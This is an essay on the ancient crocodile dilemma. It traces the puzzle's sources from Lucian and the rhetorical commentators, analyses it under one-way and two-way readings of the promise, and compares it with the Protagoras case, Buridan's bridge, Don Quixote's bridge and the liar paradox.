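# The crocodile dilemma

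## The puzzle, its earliest tellings and its logical form

The crocodile dilemma, also known as the crocodile paradox, is an ancient Greek puzzle in which a crocodile seizes a child on a river bank and promises to return the child if the parent correctly says what the crocodile will do. The parent replies that the crocodile will not return the child. If the crocodile keeps the child, the parent was right, and the crocodile owes them the child. If it returns the child, the parent was wrong, and the crocodile has given up the child to someone who failed the test. Either outcome seems to conflict with the bargain, but whether it really does depends on the exact terms of the promise, and ancient authors did not all use the same terms.

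The puzzle is one of the trick arguments that Greek logicians collected and debated. It usually appears alongside the Horns: what you have not lost, you still have; you have not lost horns; so you have horns.

### Who told it first

The earliest surviving mention of the puzzle seems to be in *Institutio Oratoria* (translated 1920), written around AD 95 by the Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian. He remarked that nobody becomes wise by knowing the "horn" and "crocodile" problems, although the ideal sage should not make mistakes even in trivial matters. He did not tell the crocodile story, presumably because his readers knew it, and his English translator supplied it in a footnote. The passage is therefore evidence that the puzzle was well known by that name, but not of how it was worded.

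The oldest source for the story is *Vitarum auctio* (translated 1915), a second-century satirical dialogue by the Greek writer Lucian. The title means roughly "Philosophies for Sale", and in the dialogue Zeus auctions off famous philosophers, each of whom has to promote what he offers. The Stoic boasts of verbal traps that silence people. He asks a buyer to suppose that a crocodile has caught his child straying beside the river and promises to return the child if he says truly what it intends to do. He then asks what the buyer would answer. The buyer doesn't know, and begs the Stoic to answer for him before the crocodile eats the child. The Stoic tells him to take courage and moves on to other puzzles, so this telling includes neither the answer that the crocodile will keep the child nor a solution.

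The Stoic for sale is Chrysippus (about 280 to 207 BC), the third head of the Stoic school and its great logician. A. M. Harmon's 1915 translation labels the speaker only "Stoic", but the Fowler brothers' 1905 translation, quoted at length in Tim Conley's *Did he bring his crocodile?*, names him as Chrysippus. In a later joke, the Stoic declares that nobody becomes wise without taking hellebore, the ancient remedy for madness, three times in a row, which also points to Chrysippus, who was rumoured to have done so. Lucian mentions the crocodile again in his *Dialogues of the Dead*, where the ghost of Diogenes the Cynic sends word to the living philosophers to stop putting horns on each other and making crocodiles. The novelist James Enge (2026) writes in *"Ixnay on the Ocodilecray!" Lucian Against the Paradoctors* that this line baffled him until he found the puzzles behind it.

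Enge thinks Chrysippus probably invented the puzzle, and Hans von Arnim's *Stoicorum veterum fragmenta* (1903), the standard collection of early Stoic texts, files the testimony about the crocodile under his name. But a satirist's choice of speaker is weak evidence. In the same scene, Lucian has Chrysippus advertise four more puzzles, the Reaper, the Master, the Electra and the Veiled Figure, all of which are older than Chrysippus. The Reaper and the Master came from a circle of logicians active before him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialectical School* (2004), and the founder of Stoicism paid to learn seven versions of the Reaper. The other two appear in the list of arguments that the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius credits to Eubulides of Miletus, a logician of the fourth century BC. Lucian was evidently willing to give Chrysippus older puzzles, and the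 crocodile could be another of them.

Diogenes Laertius lists seven puzzles invented by Eubulides, including the Liar and the Horns. The crocodile dilemma is not among them, so the list does not support attributing it to him.

In *Crocodilites*, the classicist Rui Miguel Duarte (2010) considers both a Stoic origin for the puzzle and one 150 to 200 years earlier. He considers the earlier date because some closely related stories feature real sophists of the fifth century BC, such as Protagoras. He calls both hypotheses conjecture, which seems right. The earlier one is perhaps weaker, since anyone could have made up an anecdote about Protagoras later.

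The puzzle's name does connect it with the Stoics. Hermogenes of Tarsus, a Greek rhetorician of the second century, wrote a handbook on classifying disputes, and generations of teachers wrote commentaries on it. One of them, Syrianus, who worked in the first half of the fifth century, states that the word *krokodeilites*, roughly "the crocodile argument", comes from the Stoics. Duarte points out that this identifies who named the argument, not who thought of it.

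An anonymous commentary on the same handbook, whose oldest manuscripts date from the tenth or eleventh century, contains the familiar version of the story. In Duarte's retelling, a woman is walking with her son by the Nile when a crocodile takes the boy and offers to return him if she makes a true prediction. She answers, "You will not give him back", and claims her son. The commentators also tell the story with pirates and a seer's daughter in place of the crocodile and the boy.

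### The four cases

Let R stand for "the crocodile returns the child for good" and P for "the prediction is correct". Without "for good", the parent could follow the advice that "humane grammarians" gave the mother, according to an editor of Lucian whom Conley quotes: tell the crocodile that it will keep the child, get hold of the child for a moment, and run.

There are two promises that the crocodile might be making:

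- Under the two-way promise, the crocodile will return the child if the prediction is correct, and only if it is correct. In symbols, R if and only if P.
- Under the one-way promise, the crocodile will return the child if the prediction is correct, and there is no clause about what follows if it is wrong. In symbols, if P then R.

The parent can give either of two answers and the crocodile can do either of two things, which makes four cases.

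| Parent's answer | Crocodile's act | R | P | Two-way promise | One-way promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You will not return it" | returns the child | true | false | broken | honoured |
| "You will not return it" | keeps the child | false | true | broken | broken |
| "You will return it" | returns the child | true | true | honoured | honoured |
| "You will return it" | keeps the child | false | false | honoured | honoured |

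Under the two-way promise, R is equivalent to P. The "keep" answer is correct exactly when the crocodile does not return the child, so P is equivalent to not-R. R therefore holds if and only if not-R holds, which is a contradiction. If the crocodile returns the child, it follows that it does not, and if it does not, it follows that it does. The two rows marked "broken" in the table show this result. The crocodile can still return the child or keep it, but either way it breaks its promise.

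The other answer, "You will return it", makes P equivalent to R. The promise then becomes "R if and only if R", which is true whatever happens. The crocodile can return the child, making the prediction correct, or eat the child, making it wrong, and it keeps its promise either way. The parent therefore gains nothing by giving this answer.

Under the one-way promise, the "keep" answer still makes P equivalent to not-R, so "if P then R" becomes "if not-R then R". This is consistent, but only if R is true, because not-R would imply R. An honest crocodile therefore has to return the child. The prediction then turns out false, but the crocodile breaks no promise, since it never undertook to keep the child after a wrong answer. On this version, "You will not return it" is the only answer that forces the crocodile to return the child.

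Ancient logicians had the means to see this. Philo, one of the same circle of logicians who handed down the Reaper, held that a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. Apply his rule to the first row of the table. "If the prediction is correct, the crocodile returns the child" has a false first part there, so it counts as true, and the crocodile has been as good as its word. (Philo's rule concerns statements rather than promises, but the step from one to the other is short: a promise stands honoured if the statement of what was promised comes out true.)

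An 1867 piece in a New York magazine, which Conley reprints, presents the quarrel as two speeches that show what each side relies on. The crocodile argues that it cannot return the child either way. If the mother spoke truly, returning the child would make her statement false, and if she spoke falsely, she has not met the terms. The mother argues that the crocodile must return the child either way. If she spoke truly, the agreement entitles her to the child, and if she spoke falsely, that can only be because the crocodile has returned it.

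Both arguments are valid, but they rely on different halves of the two-way promise. The mother's argument uses only the condition that the crocodile returns the child if the prediction is correct, and the crocodile's uses only the condition that it does not return the child if the prediction is wrong. The contradiction arises only when the crocodile has promised both. If it had promised only the first, it would have to return the child, and if it had promised only the second, it could keep the child without breaking its promise.

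### Which promise did the ancient crocodile make?

The early tellings mostly word the crocodile's promise as a one-way conditional. Lucian's crocodile will return the child "if" the parent correctly says what the crocodile intends to do, and there is no "only if". The footnote to Quintilian gives the promise the same form, followed by the question of whether the crocodile had a duty to give the boy up. The answer to that question, taken literally, is clearly yes.

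The crocodile's promise to the mother by the Nile also uses a plain "if", and the anonymous commentator believes he has found a circle. If the crocodile does not return the boy, the mother's prediction is true, and the crocodile must return him or break its oath. If it returns him, the prediction is false, and the crocodile no longer has any duty to return him. The commentator thinks this makes the prediction true again.

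The last step does not follow, because a crocodile with no duty to return the boy may still return him. Assuming that a hungry crocodile will keep him whenever it can do so without perjury, as the story surely does, still does not produce a contradiction. If the crocodile keeps the boy, the prediction is true and the crocodile has broken its oath. Even a greedy crocodile therefore has to let him go, provided it is honest.

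Other commentators filled in the missing half without saying so. Sopater tells the story of the seer's daughter with enemies instead of pirates. In his version, the enemies break their oath if they keep the girl, but also if they return her, because they would be returning her to a man whose prediction was false. Returning her would break the oath only if they had sworn to return her after a correct prediction and not otherwise.

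Sopater's reading is defensible, because people commonly hear "if" in a bargain as "if and only if". A shopkeeper who says "you can have it if you pay ten drachmas" also means that you can't have it if you don't pay. Modern versions often have the same ambiguity. In *Crocodile's Dilemma*, an entry in the mathematical encyclopedia MathWorld, Margherita Barile has the crocodile promise to release the child "provided that" the father can tell what it is going to do, and calls the problem unsolvable. That is true if "provided that" means "if and only if", but if it only means "if", the father gets his child back.

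### Lucian's crocodile and its intentions

Lucian's wording also differs from all of these in a more important way. The buyer has to say what the crocodile "had made up his mind to do", in Harmon's translation, rather than what it will do. The right answer therefore depends on the crocodile's state of mind when it asks, and a crocodile can make up its mind to do one thing and then do another.

This removes the contradiction even under the two-way promise. Suppose the parent says, "You have decided to keep the child." If the crocodile had decided that, the parent is right and the crocodile must change its plan and return the child. The parent's statement remains true, because the crocodile really had decided to keep the child. If the crocodile had decided to return the child, the parent is wrong and the crocodile must keep it, again contrary to its plan. If the parent instead says, "You have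 decided to return the child," the crocodile simply carries out whatever it had decided. So the crocodile can honour its promise in all four cases. Unlike under the one-way promise about the act, no answer guarantees the child's return. The parent has to guess what the crocodile had decided, and gets the child back if the guess is right.

The paradox returns if we add that this crocodile never changes its mind. It then returns the child if and only if it has decided to, so the question about its intention becomes the old question about the act. Lucian says nothing to suggest that what the crocodile means to do and what it will do are the same, but Conley makes the related point that the supposedly winning answer depends on treating them as the same.

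Harmon saw the flaw and thought that Lucian had put it there on purpose. In a footnote he complained that earlier commentators had missed it, and explained that the father can correctly guess what the crocodile intends and so recover the child, "for an intention need not be executed". In his view, the crocodile ought to have asked, "Am I going to give up the child?" The Fowlers seem to have felt the same need to change the question. In their translation the father guesses whether the crocodile "means to restore him or not", but in their explanatory note, which Enge quotes, he says whether it will restore the child.

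Lucian may well have spoiled the crocodile puzzle deliberately. The best evidence is that he treats another puzzle in the same scene the same way. Harmon notes that Lucian's version of the Electra, about a woman who knows that Orestes is her brother but does not know that the man beside her is Orestes, gives away the trick. Lucian also deflates the Veiled Figure (do you know the man under this veil? no? but he is your father). When the Stoic tries it, the buyer answers that he would take off the veil and look. Still, Harmon's verdict depends on Lucian having had a sound version to spoil, and no earlier telling survives to compare with his. Lucian may instead have been careless, or he may have repeated the puzzle as he heard it.

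Harmon's corrected version is also a little odd. When the father says "No", the crocodile replies that he is right and that it will therefore keep the child. But this is the second row of the table, the only case where the crocodile breaks its promise on either reading.

### The liar sentence

The contradiction under the two-way promise, R if and only if not-R, is related to the famous liar paradox. That paradox arises from a sentence that means that it is itself not true, such as "This sentence is not true." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Logic* (2006) records Eubulides as the paradox's inventor.

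To derive a contradiction from the sentence, one needs the transparency of truth, the principle that asserting a sentence is equivalent to asserting that it is true. Anyone who asserts "snow is white" is committed to "'snow is white' is true", and vice versa. According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Ancient Logic*, a Greek text of about 400 BC, the *Dissoi Logoi* or "Double Arguments", already contains the view that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it says they are.

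Let L be the liar sentence, "L is not true." By transparency, a sentence is true if and only if things are as it says, so L is true if and only if L is not true. This has the same form as the crocodile's predicament, with "L is true" in place of R.

The crocodile argument also uses transparency, in the step that is easiest to overlook. The parent says that the crocodile will not return the child, so we infer "the crocodile does not return the child" from "the prediction is correct", and vice versa. The other half of the contradiction, the link between R and P, comes from the crocodile's promise.

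## Ancient rhetoricians and medieval logicians look for a way out

Teachers of rhetoric in the Roman Empire trained their pupils on invented court cases. They had to check beforehand that both sides would have something to say and that a jury could decide between them. A case that fails this test is an ill-formed question (in Greek, *asystaton*). Hermagoras of Temnos, who first organised the theory in the second century BC, recognised four kinds, the last of which was the insoluble case. None of his books survives, so nobody knows whether he used the crocodile as an example, but the later commentators whom Duarte studies did.

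### Why the case cannot be argued

Hermogenes, in *On Stasis*, set out what an arguable case needs. Duarte counts four conditions, though the English translation by Malcolm Heath runs two of them together:

1. The case contains a person and an act for the jury to judge, or at least one of these.
2. Each side has believable arguments that differ from the other side's.
3. The arguments on both sides are strong.
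4. The answer is neither obvious nor prejudged, and the jury can reach a conclusion.

In one of Hermogenes' examples of failure, a brothel-keeper traps and kills ten young revellers. His trial is one-sided because he has no strong defence. In another, two rich young men have beautiful wives, and each catches the other coming out of his house and accuses him of adultery. Whatever either man says counts equally against himself.

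The insoluble case fails the fourth condition. In Hermogenes' example, Alexander the Great is told in a dream not to trust dreams, and he asks for advice. If his advisers tell him to trust dreams, he must trust this one, and so must not trust any. If they tell him not to trust dreams, he will be following the advice in the dream.

The crocodile dilemma fails in the same way. There is an act to judge, and the mother and the crocodile both have many arguments to make. But carrying out either ruling removes the reason for it, because the mother's prediction turns out wrong if the child is returned and correct if he isn't. Some teachers also called this kind of argument "the saw", because its premises rest on one another as a saw rests on what it cuts.

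### The seer and the pirates

A talking crocodile was awkward material for a mock trial, so, according to the commentators, someone made up a more realistic version. In it, pirates seize a seer's daughter and promise to return her if he correctly predicts what they will do. He says they will not return her, then claims her on the basis of that prediction. Duarte finds that Hermogenes' commentators used this version more than the original.

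Sopater's proof that the captors break their oath either way needs a two-way promise. He also saw that each side, by winning its argument, would prove the other side's point, since the seer's prophecy would be false if he got his daughter back and true if the pirates kept her.

Two other commentators explained more carefully than Sopater what is wrong with returning the girl. In a later adaptation of Sopater's commentary, pirates who return her give her to a liar, and pirates who keep her break their oath. The anonymous commentator who told the story of the mother by the Nile wrote similarly that if the pirates return the girl, they do not do what the seer said, and if they keep her, they do not do what they said.

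Only the second of these is perjury, since the pirates never promised to make the seer's prophecies come true. Yet in the anonymous version they decide to keep her, the one choice that breaks their oath on any reading.

### Adding a date

Teachers found ways to repair these insoluble cases. Sopater added a circumstance, usually a time. If the seer says, "You will not return her today," the case becomes arguable. The anonymous commentator preferred "now", reasoning that the pirates may still return her later.

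With the original prediction, "You will not return her", the seer is right only if the pirates never give her back. The remedy works because adding "today" lets him be right and still get her back tomorrow.

| What the pirates do | "You will not return her today" | Two-way promise | One-way promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| return her today | false | broken | honoured |
| return her tomorrow | true | honoured | honoured |
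| never return her | true | broken | broken |

The teachers offered this as a way to set a better exercise, but it would also help the parent. Under the two-way promise, neither of the usual answers obliges the crocodile to return the child, but "You will not return it today" does if the crocodile has set no deadline. An honest crocodile must then keep the child overnight and return it afterwards. Under the one-way promise the child also comes back, perhaps sooner. If the crocodile has promised to return the child today or not at all, however, adding "today" to the prediction makes no difference and the contradiction is back.

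Sopater treated Alexander's dream in the same way. If the dream warns Alexander only against later dreams, it does not warn against itself, and he can follow it without difficulty. Some commentators, relying on Aristotle, thought the dream was well formed even without this change. The anonymous commentator objected that philosophers' subtleties had no place in rhetoric, although Duarte notes that he then went into them himself.

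### Protagoras sues his pupil

Ancient writers disagreed about whether another famous puzzle belonged with the crocodile dilemma. The sophist Protagoras agreed to teach Euathlus, who would pay the fee once he had won his first court case. Euathlus finished his training but took no cases, so Protagoras sued him. Protagoras argued that he would get his money either way. If he won, the court would order Euathlus to pay, and if he lost, Euathlus would have won his first case and would owe the fee under their agreement. Euathlus replied that he would pay nothing either way. If he won, the court would have released him, and if he lost, he would still not have won a case.

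In the Roman author Aulus Gellius's version, the judges postponed their decision to a distant day. In another version, about the early Syracusan rhetoric teacher Corax and his pupil, the judges lost patience and threw them both out.

Syrianus, the commentator who traced the crocodile's name to the Stoics, extended that name to every insoluble case that arises from an accusation, including this one. Gellius instead called this case "reversible", meaning that an opponent can turn the argument with equal force against the person who made it. In Hermogenes' own example of a reversible case, one man demands repayment of a loan with interest, and the other insists that the money was a deposit, which bears none. When the assembly then cancels all debts, the first man says that the money was a deposit and he wants it back, and the second says that it was a loan and he no longer owes it.

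Syrianus's grouping has some merit. The anonymous commentator noted that both cases leave the judges stuck. A verdict for Euathlus would also falsify his defence that he had not won a case, much as returning the child falsifies the prediction that led to its return.

But the difficulty in Euathlus's case comes from a conflict between the agreement and the verdict, not from a prediction that undermines itself. He must pay under the agreement if he wins and under the verdict if he loses. Each man appeals to whichever favours him at that point in the argument. If one takes precedence over the other, there is a definite answer about the fee, whoever wins.

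Gellius's label therefore seems the better one. A court that went strictly by the agreement could even rule for Euathlus, because he has not yet won a case, and Protagoras could then sue again the next day on the basis of that verdict. Sopater said the agreement should have set a period of two years or more for the pupil's first victory. Someone judging the crocodile's case cannot choose between an agreement and a verdict, since there is only one promise.

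### The bridge

Fourteenth-century logicians at Oxford and Paris discussed the bridge puzzle, which closely resembles the crocodile dilemma. The keeper of a bridge lets anyone cross who speaks truly and punishes anyone who speaks falsely. A man arrives and says that the keeper will punish him.

Buridan's bridge resembles the crocodile dilemma but may not descend from it. Paul Égré (2022), in *Truth and Falsity in Buridan's Bridge*, writes of its "earlier roots" in the crocodile and the suit of Protagoras, but identifies no text through which a medieval author could have learned of them. Stephen Read, in *Theories of Paradox from Thomas Bradwardine to Paul of Venice*, judges that medieval interest in the liar and similar puzzles arose independently of the ancient discussions, and largely in ignorance of them.

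According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Insolubles*, the ancient passage that medieval authors did regularly cite is Aristotle's, about a man who swears that he will break an oath. He keeps that oath by breaking a different one. This is a paradox only if both are the same oath, so medieval logicians had to add a good deal of their own. They may well have invented the bridge puzzle without drawing on the crocodile dilemma.

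The bridge puzzle also differs from the crocodile dilemma in that the keeper says both what he will do if the man speaks truly and what he will do if he speaks falsely. The crocodile usually says nothing about wrong predictions, so it can return the child after one without breaking its word, an option the keeper doesn't have.

### Bradwardine finds the man's sentence false

Thomas Bradwardine wrote his treatise on "insolubles", the medieval name for such paradoxes, at Oxford in the early 1320s. In his version of the puzzle, all those who speak the truth, and only those, will cross the bridge. Socrates, a stock character in medieval logic, says, "Socrates will not cross the bridge." (In a gentler variant, the truthful receive a penny, and Socrates says that he won't get one.)

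Bradwardine answers that Socrates has spoken falsely and will not cross. If Socrates crossed, his sentence would be false and the rule would bar him from crossing, so he does not cross. Although this is just what Socrates said would happen, Bradwardine denies that he therefore spoke truly and should cross.

Bradwardine's reason depends on an unusual theory of what sentences mean. He holds that a sentence signifies everything that follows from it in the circumstances, and that it is true only if all of that is so. Under the rule of the bridge, if Socrates does not cross, he has not spoken the truth, so his sentence signifies both that he will not cross and that the sentence itself is false. Bradwardine argues that any sentence that signifies its own falsity also signifies its own truth. Since no sentence can be both true and false, things cannot be entirely as Socrates' sentence signifies,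 and it is false.

This keeps the rule intact but gives up the transparency of truth. Socrates said that he would not cross the bridge, and he will not, yet what he said is not true. A bystander who used the same words would presumably speak truly, because the bystander's sentence does not signify its own falsity. John Hunter, a later logician who adopted this part of Bradwardine's approach, accepted a similar result for the liar paradox. He held that two sentences can sound alike but signify different things.

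Bradwardine's successors admired him, but few accepted his principle about signification. John Dumbleton, another fourteenth-century logician, objected that a necessary truth follows from every sentence. If the existence of a first cause is a necessary truth, then on Bradwardine's principle every sentence, whatever its subject, signifies that there is a first cause.

Another difficulty is that Bradwardine assumes the rule will hold. A keeper can break his own rule, and the puzzle is whether he can avoid doing so. Applied to the river bank, the same reasoning would let a crocodile that had made the two-way promise keep the child and tell the mother that her prediction, "You will not return him," had turned out false.

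### Buridan finds the oath false

A little later, in Paris, John Buridan discussed the bridge in his collection of logical puzzles, the *Sophismata*. In his version, Plato owns the bridge and guards it with soldiers. Socrates pesters Plato to let him cross, and Plato loses his temper and swears to let him cross if the first thing Socrates says is true, and to throw him in the water if it is false. Socrates says, "You will throw me in the water." Buridan then asks whether Socrates' sentence is true, whether Plato's oath is true, and what Plato must do to keep it.

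Buridan answers the first question by saying that the sentence is either true or false, but not yet determinately one or the other. It concerns something Plato is free to do or not do, so nobody can know whether the sentence is true until he acts. Buridan does not give it a third status between truth and falsity. He treats it like any other statement about a person's future free choice, and he does not need Bradwardine's hidden meanings.

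His second answer is that Plato's oath is false. If Plato throws Socrates in, Socrates spoke truly and Plato should have let him cross. If Plato lets him cross, Socrates spoke falsely and Plato should have thrown him in. Either way, Plato breaks one half of the oath. Égré shows that this argument is sound in ordinary logic. Like the crocodile that makes the two-way promise, Plato is free to choose either action but cannot keep his word.

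Third, Buridan says that Plato does not have to keep his oath, and should not have sworn it in that form. He should have made an exception for any statement by Socrates that would itself make the oath impossible to keep.

This third answer holds because, once Socrates has spoken, nothing Plato could do would fulfil the oath. The oath's being false would not be enough to release Plato. If someone promises to repay a loan and then doesn't, the promise was false in Buridan's sense, but it was still binding. The release frees Plato both from his duty to throw Socrates in and from his duty to let him cross, so Buridan leaves Socrates's fate up to Plato.

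Buridan's wording, taken literally, leaves Plato one way to keep his word. *Buridan's bridge, which makes an ass out of Socrates*, a post on the blog Paradox of the day, suggests that Plato let Socrates cross and then throw him into the river from the other side. Socrates would then have told the truth and crossed. This works because he can both cross the bridge and end up in the river, but it fails in Bradwardine's version, where he says that he will not cross.

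### Sancho Panza lets the man go

The most famous telling is in the second part of Miguel de Cervantes' *Don Quixote* (1615), chapter 51. Sancho Panza, Don Quixote's squire, has become governor of an "island" called Barataria and has to settle difficult cases. One comes from a bridge where the law requires everyone who crosses to swear where he is going and why. Four judges let those who swear truly pass, and hang those who swear falsely on a gallows nearby. A man has sworn that he is going to die on that gallows, and for no other purpose.

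The philosopher Dale Jacquette thought this version easy to solve, because he took the oath to be about the man's intention. If the man came to be hanged, he swore truly even if the judges let him go, just as Lucian's parent could be right about the intention of a crocodile that later changed its mind. Égré replies that this reading depends heavily on the English translation of the words for "and for nothing else". The law requires travellers to state their purpose, which supports Jacquette's reading, but the judges in the novel plainly treat the oath as a prediction, since they reason that if they let the man pass, he will have sworn falsely.

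Sancho first proposes that they let the part of the man that swore truly cross the bridge and hang the part that lied. His questioner points out that dividing the man would kill him. Sancho then reasons that the truth in the man's oath saves him as much as the falsehood condemns him. Since the arguments balance, he says, the judges should let the man cross, because it is "always more praiseworthy to do good than to do evil".

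Unlike the judges in the suit of Protagoras, Sancho reaches a decision. He appeals to mercy, which is not part of the law of the bridge. This gives him a reason to spare the man without settling whether the man's oath was true. Égré points out that the same concern for doing good could have led to the opposite verdict if the traveller had been a murderer on his way to kill innocent people.

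## Modern logic and the comparison with the liar paradox

The crocodile dilemma became balanced in the same way as Sancho's case once the two parties began to argue for themselves. Conley notes in *Did he bring his crocodile?* that a London periodical printed "The Crocodile's Syllogism" in 1824. The two speeches in the New York version of 1867 break down into four steps.

| Who argues | If the prediction is | Then | Because |
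|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodile | true | the child stays with the crocodile | that is what the mother predicted |
| Crocodile | false | the crocodile must keep the child | it promised to return the child only after a correct prediction |
| Mother | true | the crocodile must return the child | it promised to do so after a correct prediction |
| Mother | false | the crocodile returns the child | otherwise her prediction would be true |

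Each side appeals once to the promise and once to the facts. Only the second row depends on the two-way promise, so the crocodile loses the argument if the promise is one-way.

Even under the two-way promise, neither side proves quite what it wants to. The first and last rows concern what happens, and no duty follows from them. If the mother's prediction is true, the crocodile keeps the child, but it may be wrong to do so. The crocodile's two arguments show that returning the child would break the promise, since the prediction would then be false, and the mother's two arguments show that keeping the child would break it. Each side has a good argument against what the other wants, but neither shows that it has a right to the child.

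### Carroll's crocodile

In *Symbolic Logic. Part II*, which he left in unpublished proofs of 1896 and 1897, Lewis Carroll gave the crocodile an explicit two-way promise. It will return the baby if the mother correctly says what it will do, and will devour the baby otherwise. She cries, "You will devour it!", and the two argue as in the magazine. The German philosopher Hermann Lotze had written that there was no way out of this dilemma, but Carroll thought that he could find one with symbolic logic.

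Lewis Carroll's method was to assume the opposite of what he hoped to prove and show that every case led to a contradiction. Suppose the crocodile keeps its word to return the baby if the mother correctly predicts what it will do, and to devour the baby if she doesn't. She predicts that it will devour the baby. If she is right, the crocodile devours the baby, as she predicted, but also returns it, as promised. If she is wrong, the crocodile does not devour the baby, contrary to her prediction, but also devours it, as promised. Both cases are impossible, so Carroll concluded that "Whatever the Crocodile does, he breaks his word."

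The crocodile would also break its promise if it neither ate the baby nor gave it back. The mother's prediction would then be false, and the crocodile had promised to eat the baby in that case.

Carroll had stipulated that this crocodile's sense of honour was stronger than its love of babies. He concluded that it would act on its love of babies, since nothing it could do would satisfy its honour. He then invited the reader to try "You will restore the Baby" instead. The crocodile now keeps its word whatever it does, so its honour again gives it no basis for choosing, and Carroll feared that the result for the baby would be much the same.

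### Church's exercise

The American logician Alonzo Church set the bridge from *Don Quixote* as an exercise in his 1956 textbook, *Introduction to Mathematical Logic*. Égré reports its three assumptions, which in words are:

1. The man's oath is true if and only if he crosses the bridge and the judges hang him.
2. He crosses the bridge.
3. If the judges obey the law, they hang him if and only if he crosses and his oath is not true.

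The first two assumptions imply that the oath is true if and only if the judges hang him. If the judges obey the law, the second and third imply that they hang him if and only if the oath is not true. The oath would then be true if and only if it was not true. So the judges do not obey the law, which is what Church asked his readers to prove.

The third assumption begins with "if", which makes the judges' obedience to the law a hypothesis. Assuming outright that they obey it leads to a contradiction, but in Church's version the contradiction refutes only the hypothesis. Buridan had made the same point about Plato's oath, though Égré thinks Church may not have known this.

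The crocodile dilemma needs only two assumptions. As before, let R stand for "the crocodile returns the child for good" and P for "the prediction is correct". Let K stand for "the crocodile keeps its promise".

1. P if and only if not-R, because the parent gave the "keep" answer.
2. If K, then R if and only if P, because the promise is two-way.

If the crocodile's promise (K) were true, it would return the child (R) if and only if it did not (not-R), so K is false. The crocodile will break its word whether it returns the child or keeps it, but neither outcome is contradictory.

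### Duties and events

The Polish logician Kazimierz Ajdukiewicz argued in 1931 that the crocodile failed to keep its promise at the moment it let the mother speak. Piotr Łukowski (2006) quotes and discusses this argument in *Paradoksy* ("Paradoxes"). Ajdukiewicz wrote the promise as a rule for any answer the mother might give. If she says that Z, the crocodile will return the child if Z is so, and will not return it if Z is not so. If she says that the crocodile will keep the child, the rule requires it to return the child if it keeps it, and to keep the child if it returns it. These requirements are contradictory, so the rule can hold only if she never gives that answer. Ajdukiewicz reasoned that anyone who allows something that rules out what they promised has already failed to keep the promise.

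This is a little harsh on the crocodile, which could hardly have stopped the mother from giving her answer. But it set the terms and could have excluded that answer. Similarly, a man who promises someone a horse and then lets it run away already cannot keep his promise, even though the delivery day has not come.

Ajdukiewicz also held that the contract between Protagoras and Euathlus implied a contradiction, so that nobody could fulfil it. Łukowski (2006), in *O co chodzi w paradoksie Protagorasa?* ("What is the Protagoras paradox about?"), explains that the contradiction lies in what Euathlus ought to do. He ought to pay and ought not to pay, but there is no danger that he will actually do both. People can create such a conflict by choosing their words badly. They could even draw up a contract that openly obliged Euathlus, if he lost, both to pay and not to pay, and he still would not do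 both.

Łukowski removes the clash by distinguishing two senses of "pay", which can mean paying the fee under the contract or paying a sum that the court imposes. If Euathlus wins, he owes only the fee, and if he loses, he owes only the court's sum, so Protagoras gets his money either way. This works only if the court imposes something other than the fee itself. If the court orders Euathlus to pay the fee, Łukowski says that the verdict cancels the contract, which is a rule about precedence rather than a distinction between meanings.

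The crocodile has one child and one way of returning it, so a second meaning of "return" does not help, but the distinction between duties and events still applies. Another Polish logician, Andrzej Grzegorczyk, used this distinction in a 1960 version that Łukowski also reports. Grzegorczyk's crocodile ought to return the child if and only if the mother guessed correctly, and to eat it if and only if she did not. If it eats the child, she guessed correctly and it ought to have returned the child. If it does not eat the child, she guessed wrongly and it ought to have eaten it. Either way, the crocodile cannot act consistently with its duties. This is close to Carroll's result, but it makes clear that the conflict is between the crocodile's actions and its duties.

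Łukowski thinks the real problem is circularity. The crocodile has to judge whether the mother's answer is true before it can decide what to do, but it cannot judge that until it has acted. He compares this to Baron Munchausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The philosopher Eugeniusz Grodziński went further and called the crocodile's challenge meaningless, because nobody can guess the truth about something that has not yet happened.

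These objections prove too much, because they would apply equally to the answer "You will return the child." That answer is also about a future act, yet the crocodile can keep its promise by returning the child, which makes the prediction correct. It does not have to know beforehand whether the mother was right. It only has to find an act that fits the promise, and under the two-way promise no act does if she answers that it will keep the child.

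Łukowski offers two solutions. One is to ask about the crocodile's intention, as Lucian did. He adds that the mother would sensibly answer that it does not intend to return the child, since a crocodile is unlikely to steal a child in order to give it back. The other starts from two equivalences: the crocodile ought to return the child if and only if the mother answers truly, and she answers truly if and only if it has not returned the child. So the crocodile ought to return the child if and only if it has not returned it. Łukowski finds this almost a truism, because nobody can return what they have already returned.

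It is a truism only if "has not returned it" means "has not returned it so far". On that reading the mother is right as soon as she speaks, and Łukowski had already rejected such a reading because it made the crocodile's question too easy. If the prediction covers the whole future, then under the same formula the crocodile has a duty to return the child if and only if it never will, which is Grzegorczyk's conflict again.

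### How close is it to the liar?

Under the two-way promise, the mother's "You will not return the child" is true if and only if it is not true, and the same holds for the liar sentence. The liar sentence produces this contradiction through its own meaning and the transparency of truth, whereas the mother's sentence also needs the promise. Égré points out that the man at the bridge does not directly say that his own sentence is untrue. He says what the keeper will do to him, and the keeper's rule connects that with the truth of his sentence. The mother likewise talks about what the crocodile will do. Without the promise, her sentence is an ordinary prediction. If she had instead predicted that the crocodile would return the child, there would be no contradiction even with the promise.

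So the crocodile argument has an extra assumption, that the crocodile keeps its word. This is by far the easiest assumption to give up, because people sometimes break promises. Giving up transparency means accepting that a sentence can fail to be true even when things are exactly as it describes them, which is strange to accept about any sentence.

Buridan had to give up more to solve the liar paradox than to solve the bridge puzzle. Égré notes that Buridan used the same strategy on both, looking for a sentence that leads to contradiction and declaring it false. In the bridge puzzle that sentence was the oath, and he could keep transparency. "What I am saying is false" involves no oath, so he declared the liar sentence itself false and then had to deny that its falsity made it true. He admitted that, as far as the sentence's formal meaning went, the facts were as it said, but he held that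 this was not enough for truth because the sentence also reflects on itself.

Carroll supposed that the statement "I am telling a lie" could be about itself, derived a contradiction, and concluded that it could not. He argued about the crocodile in the same way, but there he gave up the crocodile's good faith instead of self-reference. His treatment of the liar is less convincing. He also considered "I am telling the truth", which leads to no absurdity, and found nothing to stop that statement from being about itself. Whether a statement can be about itself would then depend on what it says, and Carroll's only reason for thinking so is that the paradox would otherwise arise. His answer to the crocodile has independent support, because we already know that promises can fail.

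"I am telling the truth" resembles the mother's other answer, "You will return the child". Each can be true or false without contradiction, and logic does not settle which.

### Jacquette keeps the vow unbroken

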